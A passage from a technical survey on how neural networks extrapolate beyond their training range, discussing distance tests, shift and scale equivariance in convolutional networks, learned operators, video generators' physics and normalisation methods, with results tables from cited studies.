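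The units also affect whether the error curve levels off. The absolute error rises by 3, then 5, 7, 9 and 11 from band to band, so its curve steepens. The percentage error rises by less each time and approaches 100 per cent, because 5|x| − 6 becomes negligible next to x².

### SurfaceBench's single outer band

Symbolic regression methods, such as SINDy, search for a formula that fits the data. *SURFACEBENCH* (Kabra, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of them on 183 equations for three-dimensional surfaces. In its extrapolation test, the methods fitted formulas to inputs from −5 to 5 on each axis, then predicted values in a single outer band, from −10 to −5 and from 5 to 10. The band excludes the training interval, so points from that interval don't dilute the error as they did on [−6, 6], where they halved it. Methods that did well inside the training interval often did much worse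 in the band, especially on surfaces whose dominant growth changes outside that interval.

One band, like a single region of the visual analogy benchmark, cannot show where a failure begins. Kabra and colleagues learn somewhat more from the band by reporting two measures. The Chamfer distance averages the squared distances from points on each surface to the nearest point on the other. The Hausdorff distance is the largest gap between the surfaces. The Hausdorff distance often grew disproportionately outside the training interval, so they infer that the failures tend to be local breakdowns rather than a uniform drift.

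That inference needs more than one band, because an error that grows smoothly with distance also has a maximum well above its average. In the x² example, the error between 3 and 6 averages 4.5 and peaks at 12, although there is no local breakdown. Several narrower bands would show whether the largest errors are all near the outer edge, as expected if the error grows smoothly, or occur throughout the range.

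The scoring may also hide some translation and scaling errors. Kabra and colleagues align the two surfaces before comparing them, which removes differences in position, rotation and size. This is reasonable for comparing shapes, but if they align the outer band in the same way, a formula that is too high by the same amount throughout the band gets a perfect score.

With two or more inputs, an "outer band" is ambiguous. If x and y both come from the outer intervals, the test points fill four squares at the corners of the enlarged region. This leaves out every point where only one input is outside its training range, and such points make up two thirds of the enlarged region's area outside the training square.

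### What a neural process is

In *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series*, Mohseni, Duffield and Wong (2026) moved a test window away from the training region in five steps. Their models are neural processes, which don't learn the same thing as the regression networks considered so far.

An ordinary regression network learns one function and receives only an input x. A neural process receives x together with a small data set, called the context, and predicts the value at x of the function the context came from. Researchers train it on many small data sets from different functions, until it can handle a new function without changing its parameters. Bruinsma (2022), in *Convolutional Conditional Neural Processes*, describes this as learning to learn. Transformers that learn functions in context do much the same from a prompt.

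In the simplest version, the conditional neural process, an MLP turns each context pair into a list of numbers, and the model averages these lists. A second MLP takes the average and x and returns the mean and variance of a normal distribution for the answer. Averaging lets the model accept any number of context pairs in any order.

Bruinsma shows that this model breaks down at positions outside its training range, and points out that its design allows the data to behave differently there. For example, a model of this kind that predicts the path of a thrown ball from a few recorded positions has to learn the laws of motion separately for throws at 10:00 and at 11:00, because nothing in its design requires the laws to be the same at both times.

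A translation-equivariant neural process is built so that if every position in the context moves by τ, the predicted function also moves by τ. For a throw made one hour later, it predicts the same path one hour later. The model can achieve this by using only the differences between positions. Bruinsma proves that the ideal predictor has this property exactly when the process that generates the functions is stationary, which means that its statistical behaviour is the same everywhere.

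### Six windows for nine models

Mohseni and colleagues trained nine neural processes of similar size, with 30 to 39 million parameters each, on positions between −3 and 3. They then shifted the test window by 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15. The window shifted by 3 overlaps half of the training region, and windows shifted by 6 or more don't overlap it. The functions were random smooth curves and random periodic curves, both stationary.

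The score was the log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability density a model gives to the correct values, so higher is better. The table lists the scores of six of the nine models on the unshifted window.

| Model | Equivariant | Smooth curves | Periodic curves | As the window moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional neural process | no | −0.18 | −1.17 | falls on smooth, flat on periodic |
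| The same with attention | no | −0.14 | −0.84 | falls |
| Transformer | no | 0.04 | −0.47 | falls |
| Equivariant transformer | yes | 0.04 | −0.46 | flat |
| Convolutional | yes | 0.03 | −0.65 | flat |
| Set Fourier convolutional | yes | 0.07 | −0.04 | flat |

The ordinary and equivariant transformers score almost the same on the unshifted window, so a test without shifts gives no reason to prefer either. When the window moves, only the ordinary transformer degrades sharply. The three models left out of the table also hold steady. One of them is only approximately equivariant, because it relies on a heuristic that is not guaranteed to work to move the data back towards the training region.

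Among the models without equivariance, only the conditional neural process has a flat curve on the periodic functions. Mohseni and colleagues explain that it failed to learn the task and predicted the mean of the data whatever the context. That prediction is equally poor in every window. The failure shows in the level of the curve, since the model's score before any shift, −1.17, was the lowest of the nine.

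They left sawtooth waves out of the shift test for the same reason. The conditional neural process and all four attention-based models scored −0.87 on sawtooth waves in the unshifted window, while the best convolutional model scored 1.19. A fixed normal distribution with the right mean and spread would also score −0.87 on values spread evenly between −1 and 1, so computing this baseline could have revealed the collapse from the score alone. The equivariant transformer was among the collapsed models, and because equivariance only makes a model behave the same way at new positions, it would have failed there too.

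A falling log-likelihood curve may come from larger errors, misplaced confidence or both. If the correct value is 1 away from the predicted mean, the log-likelihood is −1.4 when the model predicts a standard deviation of 1, and −48.6 when it predicts 0.1. Plotting the average error of the predicted mean as well would separate the two causes.

Given stationary functions, the exactly equivariant models had to produce flat curves, so their results confirm only that the code does what the theory requires. The stability of the approximately equivariant model and the decline of the others are more informative.

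In this test, the context moved with the window. When a model had to predict values at positions between 12 and 18, it also received examples from that range. The x² network received no examples from the region where it was tested. The test therefore measures whether a learned way of making predictions still works at new positions, not whether a model can continue a function into a region without examples. A test with a fixed context and distant queries would be fair for the periodic curves, because their pattern repeats, but it would make little sense for the smooth ones, because their distant values are almost unrelated to the context.

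A translation test also doesn't show what happens when the window gets wider. In a window of width 6, no two points are more than 6 apart, wherever the window is moved. Doubling the width allows distances between 6 and 12, which are absent from the training data even for an equivariant model. Bruinsma proves a guarantee for wider windows under the extra condition that the receptive field is limited to size R, meaning that a prediction depends only on context points within R/2 of its location. If an equivariant model's predictions differ from the ideal ones by at most ε on an interval of width 2R, they differ by at most 2M/R times ε on a wider interval of width M, with 2M/R rounded up to a whole number. If R is 3, a training window of width 6 is wide enough for the guarantee to apply, and the bound for a window of width 12 is 8ε.

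The theorem requires the ideal predictor to have a limited receptive field as well. It does not cover Mohseni and colleagues' two new models, which they designed to use context from almost any distance. Only a test on widened windows could show how those models respond to a scaling shift.

### Retraining in the far region

A falling curve can mean that a model fails to transfer what it learned or that the task gets harder farther out. Mutlu (2026), in *Wavelet-Based Parity Detection Revisited*, separated these two explanations by training new models at each distance.

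Mutlu used a chain of classical methods instead of a neural network to tell odd numbers from even ones. The chain writes each number as 32 binary digits and applies a wavelet transform, which splits a signal into coarse and fine components. For each component, it averages the absolute values and sorts the numbers into two clusters by that average. Labelled examples then show what share of each cluster is odd. The method is deliberately roundabout, since the last binary digit alone gives the answer. The task suits a distance test because the rule is just as simple for a million as for ten.

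Mutlu fitted the method to 8,000 numbers between 0 and 10,000 and then applied it unchanged to larger ones.

| Test numbers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10,000, held out | 84.26% |
| 10,001 to 20,000 | 79.98% |
| 20,001 to 50,000 | 71.51% |
| 50,001 to 100,000 | 66.32% |
| 100,001 to 1,000,000 | 59.69% |

Mutlu also fitted and tested separate models on numbers with exactly 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 or 20 binary digits. Their accuracies ranged from 78 to 88 per cent and did not collapse for the longest numbers. Accuracy was 79.29 per cent on 20-digit numbers, which run from 524,288 to 1,048,575.

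Accuracy fell by about 25 points between the first and last rows of the table. A model retrained on 20-digit numbers is only 5 points below the original held-out score, so at most about 5 points of the drop come from larger numbers being harder for this method. The other 20 come from a failure to transfer. This split is approximate because the last test range also includes numbers with 17 to 19 digits, though a model retrained on 18-digit numbers scored about the same.

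Retraining may make the task easier, because all the numbers in a band have the same length, but accuracy also improved when the training numbers varied in length. In another of Mutlu's experiments, a model fitted across the whole range from 0 to 100,000 scored 79.7 per cent on held-out numbers, while the original model scored 71.5 and 66.3 per cent on the parts of that range above 20,000. The improvement was not due to more data, since 500 training examples gave almost the same accuracy as 80,000.

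Counting the errors separately for odd and even numbers shows how the transfer failed. Among the 900,000 numbers in the last range, the original model called 360,567 even numbers odd and only 2,217 odd numbers even. It was right about 99.5 per cent of the odd numbers and 20 per cent of the even ones, so it was close to answering "odd" every time. This can't be seen from the overall accuracy of 59.69 per cent, which would be the same if the model had guessed slightly better than chance on both kinds. The model probably favoured "odd" because the averages rise with the number of 1s in a number's binary form. A final 1 raises them, but so do the additional 1s in larger numbers, so a boundary fitted to small numbers puts most large numbers on the odd side.

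The same control would work for other distance tests. If a network retrained in the far region does well, the information it needs is present there and the architecture can use it. If the retrained network also does badly, the original network's low score does not show a failure to transfer. The control needs labelled examples from the far region. These are easy to get when the experimenter generates the data, but they don't exist yet when the far region lies in the future, as with next year's weather.

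### Choosing a measure of distance

When the experimenter applies the shift, its size is the obvious measure of distance. Tests are easiest to compare when this size is given in widths of the training region. Mohseni and colleagues' last window is 2.5 widths from the training region, and the last region of the visual analogy benchmark is 5 widths away in each quantity.

If there is no known shift, one can measure how far a test point is from the convex hull of the training data or from the nearest training example. These two measures can rank points differently. Suppose the training examples are spread around a circle of radius 1. The centre is inside the hull, so its hull distance is zero, but it is 1 away from the nearest example. A point 1.1 from the centre can be as little as 0.1 away by either measure. The centre is therefore the easier case by hull distance but the harder one by nearest-example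 distance.

When inputs are not plain numbers, the result of a distance test can depend on the space used to measure distance. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, trained transformers to reconstruct short arithmetic programs from 1,000 input-output pairs. They arranged about 7 million programs in two spaces, one based on code structure and the other on the shape of the output curve. In each space, they trained on programs near the centre and tested on the outermost fifth.

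| Space | Solved at first attempt, inner programs | Solved at first attempt, outer programs |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the code | 18.8% | 13.0% |
| Shape of the output curve | 13.1% | 13.1% |

The relative loss is 30 per cent when distance is measured by structure and zero when it is measured by output shape. The output-shape result is little evidence about translation or scaling, because Voigt and colleagues standardise each program's outputs before comparing them, so two programs whose outputs differ only by an added constant and a positive factor are at distance zero. The structure result has the ambiguity that Mutlu's control removes, since programs with unusual structures may simply be harder to reconstruct. Training a model on the outer programs would show whether they are harder.

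Voigt and colleagues also measured the distance from each test program to its nearest training example. When the test programs came from a different distribution than the training programs, those the model solved were closer to the training data on average than those it failed. When both came from the most varied of their distributions, there was practically no difference. Proximity seems to matter more when a test includes regions that the training data covers sparsely, but it may again be confounded with difficulty.

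Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, use a similarity measure that depends on the network itself. Like the neural tangent kernel, it compares inputs by the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its parameters, but it takes these derivatives at the parameters the network has during training. Two inputs are similar if their vectors of derivatives point in similar directions.

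This measure can match the task better than distance in input space. In a network trained on a square wave, two inputs on either side of a jump can be close together but far apart by this measure. In another test, Guo and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on printed ones. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two kinds of digit were more similar.

The measure has two drawbacks for distance tests. Its values depend on the network, so a graph comparing two networks has no common horizontal axis. It can also miss a scaling shift completely. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number k also multiplies all the derivatives with respect to the weights by k. Their direction does not change, so an input enlarged a hundredfold counts as identical to the original. This is appropriate for a linear target but badly misleading for x².

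### Nearly everything is outside the convex hull

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argued in 2021 that in high dimensions nearly all test points lie outside the convex hull of the training data. If extrapolation means prediction outside that hull, then networks with high-dimensional inputs extrapolate almost all the time, and it is wrong to apply the term only to a test's shifted inputs.

Suppose, for example, that training and test points come from the same distribution, with 100 independent coordinates that each follow a standard normal distribution. A new point then typically lies about 10 (the square root of 100) from the centre. The hull can contain that point only if at least one training point lies 10 or more from the centre, measured along the direction of the new point. Each training point's position along that direction also follows a standard normal distribution, so the chance that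 it exceeds 10 is less than 1 in 10²³. Even with a billion training points, the new point would almost certainly lie outside the hull.

With four coordinates instead of 100, the typical distance is 2, and about 2 per cent of training points lie at least that far out in any direction, so the hull of a thousand examples contains most new points.

One can accept the geometry and still object to defining extrapolation as falling outside the hull, because an ordinary test set can lie entirely outside it without any shift, as in the 100-dimensional example and in CIFAR-10. Distance from the hull can still distinguish such a test set from a heavily shifted one. For example, the farthest visual analogy squares are much farther from their hull than any CIFAR-10 test image is from its own, when both distances are measured in hull diameters.

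Another reply is that the number of raw inputs may be the wrong dimension to count. Only four quantities vary in the visual analogy pictures, and in those four dimensions it is easy to describe the hull and choose test points outside it. This reply works best when the experimenter generated the data and knows which quantities vary. For photographs, it requires a small set of features that captures what matters, and Yousefzadeh and Mollick found that the CIFAR-10 test images were still outside the hull even when they used a trained network's features.

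Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun's claim is a good reason not to use hull membership as a yes-or-no test on high-dimensional data. It does not weaken the evidence from tests that move the inputs by a known amount, because those tests do not use the hull to measure how far the inputs have moved.

### A checklist for distance tests

- Mark the chance level on the graph. If simple elimination of wrong options beats blind guessing, as it does in the visual analogies, mark that level too.
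- Score a trivial predictor at every distance, such as the training mean or the most common class. A model that does no better has failed even if its curve is flat. For classifiers, count the errors in each class separately, because a model that always gives the same answer can hide behind an average.
- Give regression errors in absolute terms and relative to the size of the true values. Leave the training region out of the average, or report it as a separate band.
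- Shift in both directions and keep the results apart. The neural process, parity and visual analogy tests all go from lower values to higher ones, and a network can continue quite differently on the other side.
- Train several networks from different random starts and show the spread at each distance. With 900,000 test numbers, the sampling error of Mutlu's last score is only about 0.1 percentage points, but the score comes from a single fitted model. A large test set cannot show how much another training run would have changed the result.

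## Objects at new positions, sizes and speeds in images and video

The network that failed on the green-square analogies had a convolutional encoder. Convolutional networks don't necessarily work equally well wherever an object appears in a picture, although many people expect them to. Convolution itself treats all positions alike, but most convolutional networks also contain steps that depend on position. Convolution also gives no comparable guarantee for an object's size or speed.

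### A filter follows a moving object

A convolutional layer multiplies a short list of weights by the pixels beneath it, adds up the products, moves one place along and repeats. With the weights (−1, 2, −1), the row 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 gives 0, −1, 2, −1, 0, 0, 0. If the bright pixel moves two places to the right, the output becomes 0, 0, 0, −1, 2, −1, 0. The output pattern also moves two places to the right, so the layer is equivariant to the movement. A ReLU acts on each number separately, so it preserves this property. Adding up the ReLU's outputs over all positions gives 2 in both cases, so the sum is invariant to the movement.

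In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) point out that a network built only from such steps gives the same output for any picture and a moved copy of it, even if the picture is unlike anything in the training data. They confirmed this with a small network on CIFAR-10 images shrunk to sizes absent from training. This guarantees only consistency, so a network that misclassifies a picture will misclassify the moved copy in the same way.

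A final dense layer can destroy translation invariance because it has a separate weight for every position in the feature map, the grid of numbers that the convolutions produce. Suppose every training object is on the left and the map is zero on the right. Each weight changes in proportion to its input, so the weights for the right-hand positions keep their random starting values. The network then uses these untrained weights to score an object on the right. Global average pooling avoids this problem by averaging the map over all positions before the dense layer, which gives every position the same weight.

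### Skipping positions

Most image networks shrink their feature maps several times to save computation, usually by keeping every second position. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) shows that shifting the input can then change the output values. Its example uses max-pooling that keeps the larger number from each successive pair. The row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 produces 0, 1, 0, 1, but the same row shifted by one place produces 1, 1, 1, 1.

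A shift by two places would have moved the output by one place without otherwise changing it. In general, equivariance is exact for shifts by a multiple of the total factor by which the network shrinks its input. Azulay and Weiss give this factor as 60 for InceptionResNetV2, a large image classifier, so equivariance is exact for one in 3,600 of the possible two-dimensional shifts.

They measured the consequences on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by counting how often a one-pixel shift changed a network's top predicted class. For one version of ResNet50, a widely used classifier, the prediction changed for 14 per cent of photographs cropped as in training, and for 29 per cent of photographs shrunk to about 100 pixels and placed on a 224-pixel black background. For a version from another software library, the figures were 6 and 20 per cent. These networks are now old, but according to *Lost in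 Translation* (2024), modern networks still struggle with small realistic transformations.

The difference between the two tests matters because the networks were trained on randomly positioned crops and could have learned to ignore small shifts. Azulay and Weiss argue that they did, but only for pictures similar to the training photographs, in which objects tend to be large and central. The changes became rarer as the embedded photograph approached the usual size, and they almost disappeared for pictures whose nearest training examples were very similar. Similarity to the training data also predicted the changes better than the networks' confidence did. This suggests that the changes do not occur only because networks have low confidence on unusual pictures, where any small disturbance could alter the output.

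### Blurring before skipping

The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur a signal before discarding any of it. Zhang splits max-pooling into two steps, taking the maximum at every position and then dropping every second value, and adds a blur between them. His two example rows become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which both add up to 3. With the strongest blur, ResNet50 assigned two shifted copies of an ImageNet image to the same class 2.1 percentage points more often. The blurs raised its accuracy on ImageNet by 0.7 to 0.9 points.

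Blurring is only a partial solution because later layers can undo it. In an example from Azulay and Weiss, the blurred and shrunken rows are 0, 4, 4, 0 for one position of an object and 1, 6, 1, 0 for the next. Both rows add up to 8, but if the next layer subtracts 5 from each number and applies a ReLU, the first row becomes all zeros and the second becomes 0, 1, 0, 0. When they tested networks that used blurring on small photographs with black backgrounds, a one-pixel shift still changed the class about 15 per cent of the time.

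*Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) removed the remaining dependence on position by also replacing the activation function. The sharp corner of a ReLU creates arbitrarily fine detail, which no finite grid can represent. A quadratic function at most doubles the highest frequency in a signal, so the network can switch to a finer grid, apply the quadratic, filter out the excess detail and return to the original grid. The table compares this network with the ordinary ConvNeXt it was based on and with adaptive sampling, an earlier method that chooses which positions to keep based on the image.

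| | Ordinary | Adaptive sampling | Alias-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 82.1% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Same class after a whole-pixel shift | 94.8% | 100.0% | 100% |
| Same class after a half-pixel shift | 92.0% | 93.2% | 100% |
| Accuracy if every half-pixel-grid shift must be right | 73.7% | 79.7% | 81.0% |
| Training time | 84 hours | 93 hours | 418 hours |

Half-pixel shifts matter because a moving camera rarely moves a scene by a whole number of pixels. The alias-free network was more consistent, but it was about one point less accurate and took five times as long to train. Its advantage grew when Michaeli and colleagues tested the networks on images with increasing noise, blur and other damage. As the damage got worse, shifts reduced the other networks' accuracy by a larger share, up to 23 per cent, but did not reduce the alias-free network's accuracy. This supports Azulay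 and Weiss's view that learned invariance weakens away from the training data, whereas invariance built into the architecture does not.

### The edge of the picture

The perfect scores in the table are for circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the picture reappear on the other. When a real camera moves, new scenery enters on one side and some of the old scenery leaves on the other, and no architecture can recognise an object that has left the frame.

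The border can affect how a network processes even an object well inside the frame. Many networks surround the picture with zeros so that filters can operate at the edge. A filter with weights (1, 1, 1) then turns the uniform row 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 into 2, 3, 3, 3, 2. The lower numbers mark the ends of the row, and each further layer can carry this information farther inward. A network can therefore learn that sky is usually at the top, for example, even though its filters were meant to ignore absolute position.

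Object detection is an equivariant task because the box a detector draws around an object should move with the object. In *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, Manfredi and Wang (2020) placed each photograph at four positions differing by at most one pixel. They then compared each detector's score using the best position for each photograph with its score using the worst. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap was 5.1 points for RetinaNet, 6.4 for Faster R-CNN and 8.1 for CenterNet. Adding Zhang's blur reduced the Faster R-CNN gap to 4.6.

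For RetinaNet, on 100 photographs, the gap between the best and worst scores grew from 6.2 points with shifts of up to one pixel to 21.5 points with shifts of up to 15 pixels. This does not show that a 15-pixel shift is more harmful than a one-pixel shift, because the larger range's 256 positions include all those in the smaller range, so the gap could not have shrunk. Manfredi and Wang note that the unshifted score lies about midway between the two extremes.

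### Learning the shift from examples

Building equivariance into a network requires knowing the transformation in advance. Dinh and Deny (2026), in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, tried to learn the transformation from a limited range of examples and extend it beyond that range.

The digits came from MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The 9s were left out because a rotated 9 looks like a 6. The remaining digits were coloured blue, placed on random black-and-white checkerboards and moved in steps of two pixels with circular shifts, which gives 14 positions along each axis. Training covered only the five positions within four pixels of the centre.

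The encoder is a single linear layer that turns a picture into 70 numbers. An operator then acts on these numbers. The simplest operator shifts every number one place, so that (a, b, c, d) becomes (d, a, b, c). During training, the network is given the number of steps each digit has moved and applies the reverse operator that many times. The loss penalises any remaining difference between two moved copies of the same digit, and a classifier learns to identify the digit from the result. A digit that has moved five steps needs no new operator, because the network can apply the one-step operator five times.

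At test time, the network is not given the distance a digit has moved, so it undoes each possible shift and keeps the version closest to a set of 2,000 reference examples. The baseline has the same encoder and classifier but no operator. The next table gives accuracies for shifts in one direction, where chance is about 11 per cent.

| Shift in pixels | Vertical: baseline | Vertical: fixed operator | Vertical: learned operator | Horizontal: baseline | Horizontal: fixed operator | Horizontal: learned operator |
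|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.3% | 94.1% | 91.9% | 89.5% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| 4 (edge of training) | 79.6% | 93.9% | 93.8% | 88.2% | 94.4% | 93.6% |
| 6 | 51.1% | 93.9% | 93.1% | 80.1% | 94.3% | 92.4% |
| 8 | 23.4% | 93.6% | 92.1% | 59.4% | 94.0% | 89.4% |
| 10 | 13.6% | 93.6% | 92.1% | 38.8% | 92.7% | 82.9% |
| 14 | 16.7% | 93.7% | 91.4% | 28.3% | 89.6% | 71.7% |

The baseline falls similarly in the other direction, so its curve is bell-shaped around the training positions. The fixed operator's curve is nearly flat. The learned operator's curve is nearly flat for vertical shifts but drops by over 20 points for horizontal ones, although Dinh and Deny write in their appendix that operator models stay above 90 per cent for translations. The horizontal drop may occur because handwritten digits are usually taller than they are wide. The training shifts would then have put ink near the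 left and right borders less often than near the top and bottom, giving the encoder less training there.

The learned operator is a 70-by-70 matrix that starts out random, but an extra penalty encourages it to return every input to its starting point after 70 applications. Dinh and Deny say they did not have to match this number to the true period. However, 70 is a multiple of both 14, the number of positions, and 10, the number of angles in a parallel experiment with rotated digits, so the correct operators satisfy the penalty exactly. A period that does not divide 70 would be a harder test.

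The baseline's decline is also weak evidence about convolutional networks, since its encoder is not convolutional. A convolutional network with circular filters, no downsampling and global average pooling would be exactly invariant to moving the whole picture. The experiment is more interesting as a demonstration that a network can learn a transformation from a narrow range and apply it repeatedly. Dinh and Deny say that nobody has yet shown that this works for unfamiliar transformations in large, complex datasets. They also have no theory of how far beyond the training range an operator stays accurate, and they leave open what form the operator should take and which layer it should act on.

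### Objects of a new size

Enlarging an object multiplies its width and height, so it is a scaling shift in those quantities but not in the pixel values. A convolutional filter's width stays fixed as the object grows. The filter (−1, 2, −1) responds to a bright bar one pixel wide with −1, 2, −1, and to a bar two pixels wide with −1, 1, 1, −1. An equivariant layer would return a stretched copy of the first response, −1, −1, 2, 2, −1, −1. Because the filter's peak response falls from 2 to 1, a later unit with a threshold of 1.5 would detect the narrow bar and miss the wide one.

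Small changes in size can also change a network's prediction. Azulay and Weiss embedded photographs about 100 pixels across in larger images. When they enlarged the photographs by one pixel, the top predictions of the modern networks they tested changed roughly 30 per cent of the time.

A scale-channel network handles differences in size by processing several resized copies of a picture with the same weights and combining the results. If a network trained on digits 20 pixels tall receives one 80 pixels tall, a channel that shrinks pictures by a factor of four restores the digit to the size used in training. In Jansson and Lindeberg (2020), *Exploring the ability of CNNs to generalise to previously unseen scales*, the channels are foveated, covering the centre of the picture in fine detail and the surroundings more coarsely. The network then takes the maximum or average over channels. These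 networks recognised objects well over a wide range of sizes absent from training, and did better than ordinary convolutional networks and earlier scale-channel designs.

Jansson and Lindeberg call this a proof of concept that such generalisation is possible if the design includes assumptions about scale. Their theoretical guarantee holds for a continuous range of channels, but a real network has a limited number. With three channels that shrink pictures by factors of one, two and four, the 20-pixel digits appear in training at 20, 10 and 5 pixels. The 80-pixel digit appears at 80, 40 and 20 pixels, and the first two sizes are new to the network. If either produces a high score for the wrong digit, taking the maximum will select it.

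### Balls moving faster than in training

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether video generators can learn simple laws of motion. They are a different team from Kang, Setlur and colleagues, who studied image classifiers. The simulated videos showed a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding or a ball falling in an arc, in a world ten units wide. A generator received the first three frames of a 32-frame video and had to produce the rest.

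| | Training range | Test ranges outside |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | 0.7 to 1.5 | 0.3 to 0.6 and 1.5 to 2.0 |
| Speed | 1 to 4 | 0 to 0.8 and 4.5 to 6.0 |

For the rolling ball, the first three frames show the ball's speed, and the ball keeps that speed in the correct video. The network therefore has to learn the identity function again, but from pixels. Kang, Yue and colleagues located the ball in each generated frame, calculated its speed and averaged the absolute error. This procedure gives an error of about 0.010 even on the simulator's own videos, so no generator could be expected to score lower.

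| Generator, rolling ball | Error inside | Error outside |
|---|---|---|
| 90 million parameters, 3 million videos | 0.014 | 0.358 |
| 310 million parameters, 3 million videos | 0.012 | 0.427 |
| Stable Video Diffusion, pretrained and then fine-tuned | 0.051 | 0.908 |

The 310-million-parameter model was almost perfect inside the training range, but its error was about 35 times as high outside it. More data did not reliably help. The 90-million-parameter model's error outside the range was 0.433 with 30,000 training videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. A 456-million-parameter model trained on the 3 million videos did no better. In the other two scenarios, errors were also at least about ten times as high outside the range as inside it.

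A generator that always continued at the nearest training speed would have an error of 0.6 to 0.7, assuming that the test speeds are evenly spread and that a third of the videos have an unfamiliar radius but a familiar speed. The models trained from scratch did somewhat better, which suggests that the balls often kept part of their unfamiliar speed. Separate results for each speed would show how much of it they kept.

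Missing information about speed does not seem to cause the failure. The component of Stable Video Diffusion that compresses and restores videos reproduced the unfamiliar motions with an error of only 0.011. In the collision task, giving a generator the initial state as numbers slightly raised its error outside the training region, and describing the state in words raised it much more.

### Gaps inside the training range

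Kang, Yue and colleagues also removed speeds from the middle of the training range. A generator trained only on speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0 often changed intermediate speeds to slower or faster ones like those in its training data. When the gap was narrower, it usually kept the right speed. In the collision task, they removed square regions from the range of starting speeds for the two balls. Errors stayed small in regions surrounded by training data and became large outside the convex hull of the training speeds. The hull is a useful guide when only two speeds vary, but a generator can still fail inside it if the nearest training examples are far away.

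Kang, Yue and colleagues interpret these errors as imitation of the closest training case. Generators trained on speeds of 2.5 to 4.0 tended to speed up slower balls. When the training set also contained mirrored videos, some slow balls suddenly reversed direction. Imitation is a reasonable description, but closeness in velocity does not explain the reversals, because a ball moving right at 1.0 differs by 1.5 from the slowest training ball moving right and by 3.5 from the slowest one moving left. The researchers suggest that similarity depends on how much the pixels have to change, which would also explain why a generator trained on red balls and blue squares turned blue balls into blue squares in every test.

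More varied data did help with new combinations of familiar objects. In a separate test, each scene contained four of eight kinds of object, falling and colliding. As the number of combinations in training rose from 6 to 60, the share of videos with new combinations that human judges found physically implausible fell from 67 to 10 per cent. The number of training videos also rose tenfold, so variety may not explain the whole improvement. The new combinations also included only kinds of object seen in training, whereas the rolling-ball test used speeds that no training video contained.

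The survey *World Models* (2026) similarly concludes that current video generators capture regularities that accompany physical behaviour but do not enforce physical laws. This is a general assessment, and the survey does not repeat the experiment. Repeating it on a commercial generator would be difficult because the training videos are usually not public, so outsiders could not tell which speeds and sizes lie outside the training range.

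## Removing location and scale by normalisation

Solving a green-square analogy requires the difference in size between A and B, but not their actual sizes. Subtracting the average of the four terms and dividing by their spread removes this unneeded information. Translated and scaled copies of a problem then become identical, so a problem far outside the training region can end up inside it.

### Temporal context normalisation

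The best method in the visual analogy tests, temporal context normalisation, applies this idea to the encoder's output. The encoder turns each picture into 256 numbers, together called an embedding. Let z_jk be the k-th number for the j-th picture in a sequence of T pictures. Webb and colleagues compute

μ_k = (1/T)·Σ_j z_jk

σ_k = √[(1/T)·Σ_j (z_jk − μ_k)² + ε]

TCN(z_jk) = γ·(z_jk − μ_k)/σ_k + β.

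The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β, which start at 1 and 0. In an analogy, T is 4, counting A, B, C and one candidate for D.

Suppose that one of the 256 numbers is simply the level of the quantity that varies.

| Levels of A, B, C, D | Mean | Standard deviation | Normalised values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2, 4 | 2.5 | 1.118 | −1.34, 0.45, −0.45, 1.34 |
| 11, 13, 12, 14 | 12.5 | 1.118 | −1.34, 0.45, −0.45, 1.34 |
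| 10, 30, 20, 40 | 25 | 11.18 | −1.34, 0.45, −0.45, 1.34 |

Adding 10 to every value raises the mean by 10, so each value's difference from the mean stays the same. Multiplying every value by 10 multiplies both those differences and the standard deviation by 10, so the factor cancels when the differences are divided by the standard deviation. The normalised values still distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With the right answer, the steps from A to B and from C to D are both 1.79, but a wrong candidate at level 6 changes the first row to −1.07, 0, −0.53 and 1.60, which makes the steps 1.07 and 2.14. A number that is the same for all four pictures becomes zero, so an unfamiliar brightness shared by all the pictures in a size problem could disappear.

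Other normalisation methods use the same arithmetic but average over different sets of values. The table gives their accuracies on the translation test, where chance accuracy is 14.3 per cent.

| Method | Mean and standard deviation taken over | Region 1 (training) | Region 2 | Region 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal context | the 4 pictures of one problem | 99.1% | 77.0% | 61.6% |
| Sub-batch | the same position in 4 problems | 83.4% | 56.1% | 46.3% |
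| Sliding window | each picture and the 3 before it, across problems | 68.2% | 44.8% | 36.6% |
| Temporal context and batch together | all positions in 32 problems | 98.0% | 42.5% | 36.5% |
| Misaligned window | 5 successive pictures, across problems | 55.3% | 41.5% | 31.6% |
| Batch | the same position in 32 test problems | 99.5% | 29.0% | 30.8% |
| Layer, inside the LSTM | the LSTM's units at one step | 100.0% | 52.1% | 23.3% |
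| Layer, on the embedding | the 256 numbers of one picture | 99.0% | 25.2% | 17.2% |
| None | – | 94.8% | 23.9% | 16.7% |

Across Regions 2 to 6, temporal context normalisation made 42 per cent fewer errors than the next best method. It scored 61.6 per cent in Region 6, well above the roughly 43 per cent that a solver could get by detecting only whether the quantity rises or falls. The networks varied a lot, though. The standard error over eight networks was 4.9 points in Region 6, which implies a standard deviation of about 14 points.

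Sub-batch normalisation was a control for sample size. It also averages over four items but did much worse, so a small sample does not explain the advantage. Webb and colleagues were surprised that it came second, and speculate that averaging over so few problems adds noise that makes the network more robust.

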